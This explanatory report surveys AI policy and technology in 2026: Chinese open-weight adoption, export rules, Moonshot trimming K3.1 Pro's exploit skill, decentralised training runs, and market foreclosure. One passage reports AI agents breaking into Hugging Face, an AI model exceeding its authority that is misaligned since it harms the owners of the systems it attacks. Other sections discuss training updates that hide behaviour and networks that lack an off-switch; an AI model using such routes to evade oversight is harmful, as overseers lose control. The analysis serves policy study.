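On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They found that companies across the economy already use Chinese open-weight models, but that much of this use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). The investigators examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

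Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States. One of its systems handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so Chinese companies' sales figures would not include their use of Chinese models.

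Airbnb and Anysphere had chosen Chinese models before Fable 5 existed. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The chairmen announced their inquiry into both companies on 29 April 2026, six weeks before the shutdown. In their November report, they attribute adoption to low cost, customisation and performance near the frontier, which would attract companies even if nobody had shut down a closed model.

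The shutdown gave Chinese developers a sales argument. Zhipu AI launched its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after Fable 5 went offline, and cited the order as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. Investors may have expected customers to switch because of the shutdown, or just liked the new model.

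Nobody seems to have published figures for the whole market before and after June. Even good figures would be hard to interpret, because GLM-5.2 came out a day after the shutdown and K3 about a month later, so better models could explain any rise in the use of open weights that summer. A more informative study would compare businesses that had started using Fable 5 with similar businesses that used another closed model throughout. If the shutdown drove businesses to open weights, the Fable 5 customers should have moved more of their work there than the other group did.

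There is clearer evidence that safety filters can have this effect. The Next Web reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, filters meant to stop attackers also blocked defenders from using American closed models to analyse the agents' code. The defenders' practical choice was GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which they used to review more than 17,000 of the agents' actions.

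Price and quality therefore explain the best-documented cases of adoption. Restrictions probably matter most to users whose work triggers the filters or who cannot tolerate even a short interruption.

### Why the federal framework leaves open weights out

The voluntary review framework that the White House finished in August covers only closed models. According to Axios, it also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

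The White House has not explained the exclusion. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that a review would achieve little, because anyone can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights, and that officials want American companies to publish more models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said the administration was "extremely interested" in ways to build American open-source AI.

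The first reason justifies spending less time on a model's removable safeguards, but not skipping tests of what the model can do without them. Those tests are arguably more useful for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer cannot recall the weights later.

People also disagree about who benefits from the exclusion. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Tech Brew suggested it might instead encourage American companies to build open models to compete with the Chinese ones.

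The exclusion changes little for Moonshot or Alibaba, which were unlikely to submit models to a voluntary American review anyway. American developers could avoid a review of up to 30 days by releasing a model openly, but saving a month is little reason to give up exclusive control of an expensive model. Amazon's release of Ergo fits Tech Brew's prediction, but Amazon may have planned the release before the framework existed.

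The exclusion may not last. Officials told AI companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models later, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

### The July dispute over Chinese models

US officials had tried to limit the use of Chinese models before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures they considered in 2025:

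- putting several Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence;
- publishing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using Chinese models;
- allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches;
- using the department's powers over supply chains against Chinese open-source models.

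Colleagues who feared regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of those colleagues had left, and supporters of restrictions had a new argument in K3. The White House accused Moonshot of training K3 with banned Nvidia chips and distilling Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that several people doubted the distillation claim because Fable 5 had been available so briefly. The public could use it for about three days in June and two weeks in July before K3 came out. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers late in K3's training, but those answers are unlikely to explain most of K3's ability. Answers from earlier Claude models are a more plausible source, since Anthropic accused Moonshot in February of collecting them on a large scale.

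#### The open letter

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), and Microsoft closed the list at more than 270.

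The signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. They argued that open weights increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They accepted that developers cannot control weights after release. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that more people can find flaws in a model they can inspect.

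Some signatories also had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open-weight models, and businesses such as Replit, a coding platform that signed the letter, can reduce their costs by using these models. OpenAI and Google had less to gain because they mostly sell closed models.

#### Anthropic's reply and its critics

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worried more that an authoritarian government would build the strongest models, whether or not it published them.

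Amodei instead proposed that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, deter large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He warned that a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

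In a headline, Masnick accused Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". David Sacks wrote that Anthropic would not stop until it had crippled open source. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found the complaint about distillation hard to accept from an industry that had been sued over training on allegedly pirated books.

The Next Web compared Amodei's position with Anthropic's response to the June order. Anthropic had argued that switching off Fable 5 achieved little because other models offered the same abilities, and supporters of open weights could make the same argument against a ban on K3. But Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model that it could still monitor and withdraw, while Moonshot can do neither with copies of K3 that people have downloaded.

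Mandatory testing would probably restrict open weights more than Amodei's reply suggests. The developer of a closed model with dangerous abilities could pass by showing that its filters block them. An open-weight developer cannot rely on filters that users can remove, so it would have to show that the model lacked the abilities. The same test could therefore keep some open models off the market while allowing closed models of equal ability. This might be justified for biological weapons, but it would also protect companies such as Anthropic from competition.

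#### After the letter

The administration had debated sanctions and trade bans but backed off for now, according to *New York Times* reporting cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. In Congress, a bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

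The House chairmen went further in November, recommending that the government bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later had to pay to remove it.

The comparison works better for hidden flaws than for removal. The risk of hidden behaviour is a good reason to keep a foreign model away from a power grid. But carriers had to replace physical equipment, while a company can usually replace a model by changing its software. It would still have to adapt and test the new model, and Airbnb's heavy use of Qwen suggests this could be a lot of work.

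A wider ban would leave American companies with weaker open models. In December, it would have forced them to replace a model about three months behind the frontier with one about six months behind. Companies that needed a better model would have had to buy one from a closed developer, so a ban would probably increase concentration.

### Reducing a model's hacking skill before release

Users can remove a downloaded model's refusals, so an open-weight developer that wants to limit misuse has to change what the model can do. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro. During training, it noticed that the model's hacking skill kept rising even though nobody was trying to teach it, much as Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and in the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning,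 which rewards a model for solving problems. Moonshot removed this material from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its own choosing on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

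| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the material cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model can still exploit most of the flaws in the test, probably because building an exploit depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. Developers might have to make a model much worse at coding to remove the rest, which would give customers less reason to use it.

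The change may still be harder to undo than a refusal. Restoring the lost skill would require suitable security data and enough computing power to retrain a model with 2.8 trillion weights. A state-backed group could probably manage this, but most criminals would find it easier to use DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model, which already scored higher. K3.1 Pro therefore added little risk on this test.

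Moonshot says it does not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability. It describes K3.1 Pro as weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. This principle has a serious weakness. Closed developers release strong models with filters that block dangerous requests. If an open-weight developer matches those models' underlying abilities three months later, attackers get similar abilities without the filters. Each closed release therefore raises the limit Moonshot set for itself.

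Another open model, Zhipu's GLM 5.3, has already built working exploits for Firefox. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described a test in which the model studied security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into exploits for six releases of the browser. This was easier than finding unknown flaws, because the fixes showed where to look. But it came less than seven months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, largely for its skill at building exploits, so defenders' head start was already running out.

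### The November rule on overseas data centres

The US government has since put more pressure on the supply of Chinese open weights. Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting computing power abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

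The June order against Anthropic relied on Commerce's claim, which many lawyers doubted, that letting a foreigner use a model was itself an export. The November rule instead applies the licence requirement to the chips, which are physical goods that Commerce has long controlled.

The rule could slow Moonshot considerably. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the company expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Moonshot may lose only some of that power, depending on how many licences officials grant and how well they enforce the rule.

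If each Moonshot model is about three months behind the closed frontier at release, and a new one comes out every six months, users of open weights would be about nine months behind just before each new release. With a year between releases, they would be about fifteen months behind. This assumes that closed models keep improving at the same pace and that no other developer releases a better open-weight model.

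If open-weight models came out more slowly, defenders would have more time to fix flaws before attackers could download a comparable model. Closed companies would also face weaker competition from their cheapest rivals, and customers cut off from a closed model would have to fall back on an older open one. American developers would have to release stronger open models to compensate for the slowdown.

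## Covenant-72B and Agora: training models across many owners' machines

Users of open-weight models such as Kimi K3 still depend on a company to train and publish the next one. Decentralised training would remove that dependence by having many owners train a model together on their own computers, linked by the ordinary internet. When a US government order took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, supporters said this proved their case. Jake Brukhman, whose firm CoinFund invests in such projects, said people's access to AI was "at will", according to The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI*.

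The shutdown showed that one government can cut off a closed model everywhere. Most of the technical evidence on whether decentralised training can produce a replacement comes from two 2026 projects, Covenant-72B and Agora.

### The token rally after the shutdown

Traders responded to the order within hours. The Bittensor network pays participants in its own digital currency, the TAO token, for work such as training AI models. (A token here is a tradable asset, not a piece of text that a language model processes.) According to The Defiant, TAO rose by as much as 30% within twelve hours of the order and by about 39% over the following days. By 18 June it had lost much of that gain and was up 11% on the week. The Block's *Venice and Morpheus tokens climb* (2026) reported a 21% rise in the token of another network, Morpheus, on less than $300,000 of trading.

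A token's price depends on what traders expect other people to pay for it later, so it can rise when demand for uncensored AI looks stronger, even if nobody can yet supply it. No network trained a better model in those twelve hours. Galaxy (2026), a financial company that trades such assets, told clients that speculators had largely driven the rally and that training networks remained "orders of magnitude behind the frontier". Galaxy called open weights the first hedge against losing a closed model. Venice, whose token also rose, runs open-weight models that other developers trained.

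Growth in funding, participants or training runs would be better evidence that the shutdown helped. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* estimated in July 2025 that six start-ups had raised about $145 million in total, which gives a baseline for funding, but there seems to be no comparable total for the months since the shutdown. The two main training runs began before the shutdown. Covenant AI published its results in March, and the Agora run started on 14 May.

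The shutdown could not have added many participants to Agora, which had reached its limit of about 60 outside machines in May. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that requests to join peaked at nearly 147,000 on 22 June, ten days after the order. But the peak is weak evidence of new interest, because only tens of computers sent requests on a typical day, many of them repeatedly.

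### Why ordinary training is too slow over the internet

At each training step, the software runs the model on a batch of text and calculates how to change every weight slightly to improve the model's predictions. To share the work, a company puts copies of the model on several groups of chips and gives each group part of the batch. It then averages the changes the groups calculate and applies the average to every copy.

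In a data centre, very fast connections carry these changes between chips. Over the internet, the same exchange can take hours. A model with 72 billion weights needs 72 billion changes per step, and at 16 bits (two bytes) each, one uncompressed update is 144 gigabytes, or 1,152 gigabits. Uploading that at 100 megabits per second would take 3.2 hours. Covenant-72B's training took more than 110,000 steps, so uploading an update after each one at that speed would have taken over 40 years.

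Unreliable machines are another obstacle. Even in Meta's own data centres, the training of Llama 3 405B was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta could restart from a saved copy each time. In a network of strangers' computers, machines may leave every few minutes, and a run that restarted after each departure would make little progress.

Machines can reduce the traffic by exchanging updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each machine trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends the total change. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the inventors went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

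The copies of the model diverge while they train separately, and this hurts the result more as more machines join. Going from one machine to eight hurts it about as much as cutting the training computation by a third. Epoch AI estimates, by rough extrapolation, that a run with 10,000 machines would need six times the computation of a centralised run to reach the same quality.

Machines can also compress what they send. Covenant-72B's software divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each block. It rounds each of these to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to record its position. A block then takes 896 bits, about 1/146 of the 131,072 bits it would take at full 32-bit precision.

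Throwing away 63 of every 64 changes would normally damage training, so each machine keeps a record of what it left out. If Δ is the new change and e is the record from earlier rounds, the machine compresses 0.95e + Δ and sends the result. Whatever the compression removed becomes the new e. Small changes in the same direction therefore add up until they are large enough to send.

This compression shrinks the 144-gigabyte update to about 2 gigabytes, which takes 2.6 minutes to upload at 100 megabits per second. The reduction is 73-fold here because the example started from 16-bit numbers. If the machines exchange updates only once every 30 steps, the upload averages about five seconds per step.

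Both methods still require each participant to hold the whole model, which rules out home computers for a model of this size. The alternative is to split the model's layers across machines, so that each machine holds only a few consecutive layers and needs much less memory. But the machines then have to pass intermediate results to one another during every step, and this traffic is also too heavy for the internet unless it is compressed. Agora mainly addresses this problem.

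### Covenant-72B: anyone with eight data-centre chips

Earlier runs used participants approved by the organisers. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model, on up to 14 machines with 112 Nvidia H100 chips in total. Nous Research trained Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model, on its Psyche network. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run that anyone with suitable hardware could join.

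Each participant needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia chips built for data centres. At least 70 participants contributed at some point during the run. The organisers capped each round at 20 participants, and an average of 16.9 took part, so about 135 chips were usually contributing. The participants trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, mostly web text.

In each round, participants trained separately for 20 minutes, or 30 steps. They then uploaded compressed updates to storage run by Cloudflare, downloaded the updates selected for that round, and averaged them. This exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent about 94.5% of the time computing. For INTELLECT-1, the figure was about 82%, although its participants exchanged updates less often and its model was a seventh of the size.

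The Covenant-72B paper gives connection limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, which look too low for the 70-second figure. At those speeds, uploading 2 gigabytes takes more than two minutes, and downloading 19 such updates takes ten minutes. The 70-second figure would make sense if the speeds were in megabytes per second, eight times faster. In that case, participants needed much better connections than most homes have.

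#### Checks against dishonest contributors

Bittensor's blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, coordinated the run and paid participants. Payment gives people a reason to cheat, for example by copying someone else's update instead of doing the training. A system called Gauntlet checked for cheating. A computer acting as validator measured the model's prediction error on a small sample of text before and after applying a participant's update, and counted the update as useful if the error fell.

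Gauntlet also assigned each participant specific data to train on. Training on that data should improve the model more on it than on other text, so a participant whose update helped more with other text got a negative score. Because one small sample could be misleading, the validator ranked participants over many rounds and chose the best participants' updates for each average. The software rescaled every update relative to the median size so nobody could dominate the result by sending a very large one.

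These checks discourage laziness and crude sabotage. They would be less likely to catch someone who trained honestly on most of the data while teaching the model a hidden behaviour, because their update could still reduce the error on ordinary text.

#### Scores against centrally trained models

Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on Covenant-72B, the two earlier decentralised models and two models from conventional data centres. The K2 in this comparison comes from the research group LLM360 and is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi models.

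| | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Trained over the internet | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 32.7% | 24.2% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
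| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8% | 31.1% | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 70.3% | 63.7% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 63.3% | 57.0% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so Psyche's score was no better than guessing. Covenant-72B scored much higher than both earlier decentralised models and about the same as the two centralised ones.

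Covenant AI then trained a chat version outside the network, using example conversations. On one test of following instructions, it scored 64.7%, compared with 45.5% for K2's chat version and 40.7% for LLaMA-2-70B's. On school mathematics problems, it scored 63.9%, below K2's 79.0%.

The results show that a run of this size can work despite slow connections and changing participants. They do not show how much the method reduces quality, because the models learned from different data. Covenant-72B used a more recent collection of filtered web text than LLaMA-2, which may have hidden some of the loss. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, so in March 2026 the largest decentralised run had produced a model comparable to a centralised one almost three years old.

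### Agora: home graphics cards and a split model

Pluralis Research published Agora in July 2026, along with Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights that it had trained across many owners' machines on 500 billion tokens. The run lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June. Outsiders contributed 330 machines over that time, and more than half had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, graphics cards sold to gamers. Participants could use a home computer rather than a data centre, but it had to be an expensive one, with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and they needed a download speed of 200 megabits per second.

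Agora splits the model into seven stages, each with several layers, and many machines hold copies of each stage. Coordinating programs called trainers send a piece of text through one machine per stage. The last machine measures the prediction error, and the trainer then goes through the same machines in reverse order so that each can calculate changes to its weights. Trainers give more work to faster machines and skip any that have stopped responding.

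#### Cutting the traffic between machines

The model represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers, which every layer updates. At 32 bits per number, the lists for a text of 4,096 tokens total 671 megabits. Sending them from one stage to the next at 200 megabits per second would take more than three seconds, far longer than the machines need for the calculation.

Agora restricts what each layer can add to a mixture of the same 51 or so patterns. It does this by setting the matrix that produces each layer's output to W = ZUᵀ, where U has 5,120 rows and about 51 columns. All stages share U, and training changes only Z. The sender subtracts the parts of the list that the receiver already has, multiplies the rest by U and sends about 51 numbers per token. The receiver multiplies these by Uᵀ and adds back the subtracted parts, which recovers the original list exactly. This cuts traffic by a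 factor of 100, and the transfer takes about 0.03 seconds.

Machines holding copies of the same stage also have to keep their weights close to each other's. Every 20 steps, they average 5% of their weights in the background while training continues, so after 400 steps they have averaged every weight once. A machine's weights change while it waits for the average, so the software adds the correction to the current weights instead of overwriting them, which keeps the progress made in the meantime.

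#### Letting newcomers join

A machine that joins partway through training has to catch up without slowing the others down. Pluralis ran a gatekeeper program that checked each new machine's hardware, connection and software, then assigned it to a stage that needed more machines. The new machine downloaded a recent copy of that stage, but the copy was usually out of date by the time the download finished.

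For the next 400 steps, which was long enough to replace every old weight, it received the averaged weights but contributed nothing. It then did real training work for 100 more steps so that its optimiser (the part of the software that decides the size of each change) could adjust, while the other machines still ignored its weights. After that, it took part fully. A machine that failed two out of three averaging rounds removed itself.

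#### How well it worked

Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting repeats, but the run kept a steady speed. When many left at once around step 40,000, the prediction error rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps. Agora processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional cluster of H100s. In separate tests with a model of about one billion weights, training slowed sharply when fewer than about 85% of machines completed the averaging rounds.

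Pluralis-8B's prediction error stayed slightly above that of a centrally trained reference model. The reference run covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. It also had the same restrictions built in, so the comparison measures the harm from unreliable machines but not any harm from the compression. Avraham and colleagues report no scores on standard tests, so it is hard to compare Pluralis-8B with other models of its size.

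The run also relied heavily on Pluralis. Outsiders could join only the five middle stages, while the company supplied every machine in the first and last stages and four in each middle stage, 44 in total. If all 44 were as fast as those in the first and last stages, Pluralis provided about 56% of the pooled computing power. Only its machines did the averaging. Avraham and colleagues say that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". They aim for a version that works without a central organiser.

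### A thousandfold gap in computing power

A common estimate for the computation in a training run is 6 × weights × tokens, since each weight takes part in about six operations for every token. For Covenant-72B, that gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, or about 1,050 times as many.

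The gap to the newest models may be larger. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that training Mythos 5 took 1.3 × 10^27 operations, about 2,700 times as many as Covenant-72B. Anthropic has not published a figure. Agora's run used 3.1 × 10^22 operations, and Grok 4's used about 16,000 times as many.

To match Grok 4 in the same time and with the same efficiency, Covenant AI would have needed nearly 18,000 participants per round, with about 140,000 B200s in total. The world has enough chips for this. Epoch AI put the global stock at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, and the leading developers probably use less than half of all AI computing power, according to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. But much of the rest is already used for other work, and its owners would want payment.

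Each Covenant-72B participant downloaded every selected update. With 18,000 participants, each would have to download about 35 terabytes every 20 minutes, so the software would also have to combine updates in groups before passing them on. Splitting a model by layers becomes easier with size, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic but quadruples the calculation, leaving more time to send each piece. Avraham and colleagues have shown this only in theory for models larger than their 8.6-billion-weight one.

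Training across universities brings further problems, because old and new chips work side by side and firewalls block incoming connections. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) concluded in October that these obstacles remained unsolved at the necessary scale. Their system avoids the firewalls by having every site connect to a central server, which makes joining easier but gives the run a single point of control. They tested it only on models of up to about one billion weights.

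Epoch AI found that the computation used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that these trends will continue, and thinks decentralised developers are unlikely to gather as much computing power as frontier developers this decade.

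Its comparisons suggest that paying participants will matter greatly. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, simulated proteins for medical research. In 100 days at its peak speed, it would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly a twenty-fifth of what Grok 4 used. Bitcoin pays its participants, and they have built about $30 billion worth of equipment. That equipment cannot train AI models, but the same money would buy enough suitable hardware for a training run larger than Grok 4's.

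More computing power would not be enough for decentralised groups to match the leading companies. Those companies also have large private datasets, as the investor Haseeb Qureshi told The Defiant, and can adopt any useful technique that decentralised groups publish. Prime Intellect itself trained INTELLECT-3, a larger successor to its earlier models, in a centralised setting.

A network can avoid much of the gap by starting from a downloaded open-weight model. Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2, in which participants' machines attempted problems and a smaller group of machines trained an existing 32-billion-weight model on the results. This suits slow connections because most of the work is generating answers, which machines can do separately. However, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that the resulting model seemed to do worse than the one it started from, though perhaps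 for reasons unrelated to decentralisation. The approach also depends on a company publishing good weights.

The gap may not matter to some users. The Decentralization Research Center found that alternatives to the large AI companies do not need to match the frontier. A group of hospitals could train a modest model together on records that none of them would give to an AI company. But for customers who lost Fable 5 and wanted something equally strong, centrally trained open-weight models were far better options, trailing the frontier by months.

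### Models that no participant can copy

Covenant AI published its finished model and several intermediate versions under a permissive licence. The model is therefore open, but participants earn nothing from its use because anyone can run it for free. Pluralis wants to solve this by ensuring that no one has the complete weights. People would have to use the model through the network, which could charge them and share the money among those who trained it.

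Splitting the model by layers provides some of this protection, because each participant holds only one stage. But a participant could repeatedly leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected all the stages. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the stages regularly so that those collected at different times do not work together.

Suppose one stage ends with a matrix V and the next begins with a matrix U. The software picks a random invertible matrix T, replaces V with VT and U with T⁻¹U, and deletes T. T and T⁻¹ cancel out when the model runs, so it gives the same answers as before. If someone copies the first stage, then copies the second after several such changes, the two copies won't match, and the person won't have the matrices needed to align them.

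In tests on models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights, 10,000 of these changes had essentially no effect on the quality of the predictions. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed the model's answers by about 3%. An attacker who joined mismatched pieces and retrained them needed at least 60% as many tokens as training from scratch would take. That would strongly deter attacks on a model that is expensive to train, but nobody has shown that the figure holds for large models. The design also assumes that an attacker controls only a small part of the network.

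Agora only partly achieved this separation. Pluralis had machines in every stage and saved copies of the stages, so it could have assembled the whole model, though no outside participant could.

Such a model is more accurately described as "collectively owned" than "open". It is open in that anyone may help to train it, and the developers can publish the code and also the data, which most open-weight developers withhold. But as with a closed model, users have to send requests and pay whatever the network charges, researchers cannot inspect the complete weights, and a hospital cannot download the model and adapt it privately. If too many participants leave, the model may disappear, whereas a downloaded copy of Covenant-72B would keep working.

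The design could have one safety advantage over open weights, because a user who cannot obtain the weights cannot retrain the model to remove its refusals. But if the refusals are inadequate, they may also be difficult for anyone to correct.

### Who could stop, test or withdraw such a model

In June a single letter to Anthropic took two models offline. A fully decentralised network would have nobody to send such a letter to. If participants in one country obeyed an order to stop, the software could pass their work to machines elsewhere. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* calls this the "no off-switch" problem, and points out that it goes further than the problem with open weights. A large open-weight model usually needs a data centre to run, and a government can find a data centre. If the network also ran the model across its participants' machines, there would be no data centre to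 find.

Some supporters want this result. Many proposals for regulating AI rely on training a frontier model taking so many specialised chips that officials can find them and control who gets them. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that decentralised training "attacks this bottleneck directly" and would let networks of smaller groups build capable models. Qureshi invests in digital currencies but worries about who else would benefit. "I don't want North Korea to have Mythos," he told The Defiant, referring to a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

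A government could probably have stopped either of the 2026 runs, at least for a while, by ordering its organiser to end it. Pluralis issued the credentials that machines needed to take part and could have ended its run by refusing to renew them. Covenant AI wrote the training plan and changed it when progress stalled, and all of its run's updates went through Cloudflare's storage. A later system with no organiser, which Pluralis is aiming for, would be harder to stop.

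A decentralised model could be easier to test than a closed one. Covenant AI published intermediate versions of its model, so an outside body could examine it at several stages without anyone's permission. Britain's AI Security Institute had to rely on Anthropic's cooperation, and lost its early access to Mythos 5.1. But a tester who found something dangerous in a decentralised model could only publish a warning. No company would be responsible for delaying the release or adding safeguards, and nobody could recall copies already downloaded.

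Decentralised training currently adds almost no marginal risk because the models it produces are weak. An attacker has no reason to use Covenant-72B when Kimi K3.1 Pro is far more capable and also available to download. That would change if decentralised training caught up with the best open-weight models, or if companies stopped publishing strong weights and decentralised networks became the main source of them.

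Large public runs are also hard to hide, because the organiser has to recruit strangers. Agora's public dashboard showed the number of machines and the model's progress. A run on the scale of Grok 4's would need well over 100,000 advanced chips, whose sale the United States already restricts. Officials would have plenty of warning, but they might not be able to stop the run.

The same techniques could help a company hide a training run by dividing it among several cloud providers, so that each part fell below the size that officials watch for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting a large bank deposit to avoid reporting rules, and warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run on 100,000 H100s spread over 20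 data centres. Inspectors enforcing a treaty would have to monitor all 20, including sites that would otherwise have seemed too small to matter. Cloud providers could look for customers whose machines exchange large updates with other sites, but only if the providers shared information with one another.

If decentralised training runs keep growing 20-fold a year, one could cross the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk in 2027. The threshold is 10^25 operations, about 21 times what Covenant-72B used. For a run organised like Covenant-72B, the Act's extra duties would presumably fall on Covenant AI, but it is unclear who would have to comply if a run had no organiser.

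## Tiered access and market concentration

Decentralised training is years away from producing a frontier model, and the best open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so a company that needs the strongest model has to buy access from one of a few closed developers. If the developer grants access to some companies and refuses their competitors, it may influence which of them win business.

### How withholding a model can create market power

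Economists call it foreclosure when a company uses its control over an essential input to weaken rivals or favour partners in markets that depend on that input. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) applied the idea to AI in April, shortly after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

In Besanson's theory, one supplier sells API access to an AI model and also sells an app built on it. Several identical rivals build competing apps on the same API. An app's quality depends partly on the AI service and partly on its developer's work. Customers compare quality and price, and a standard formula called logit demand converts their preferences into market shares. Under this formula, a slightly worse app loses some of its customers but not all.

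The supplier could give rivals a slower or less reliable service than its own app gets. It would win customers from them, but some rivals would leave and stop paying for the API. Besanson finds that discrimination pays when

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is the gain from winning customers. It grows with the share of an app's quality that comes from the AI service (α) and with the supplier's profit on each sale of its own app (m). S is the market share of the supplier's app, and s is the share of each rival's app. The right side is the lost API revenue, which depends on the API price (p), the chance that a rival stays in the market (ρ) and how strongly that chance responds (η) to the quality of service the rival gets (q). A supplier therefore has more reason to discriminate when its own app is profitable, and less when its rivals can easily leave.

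Besanson uses two measures for the case where the supplier withholds a model altogether. The tier gap, τ, is (F − B) / F, where F is the withheld model's score on a test and B is the public model's. Partner exclusivity, κ, is the share of paying customers who cannot use the withheld model. Besanson concludes that the supplier gains more from foreclosure as either measure rises, provided the other is above zero. The gain lasts until the supplier releases the model, because competition among public models does not reduce it.

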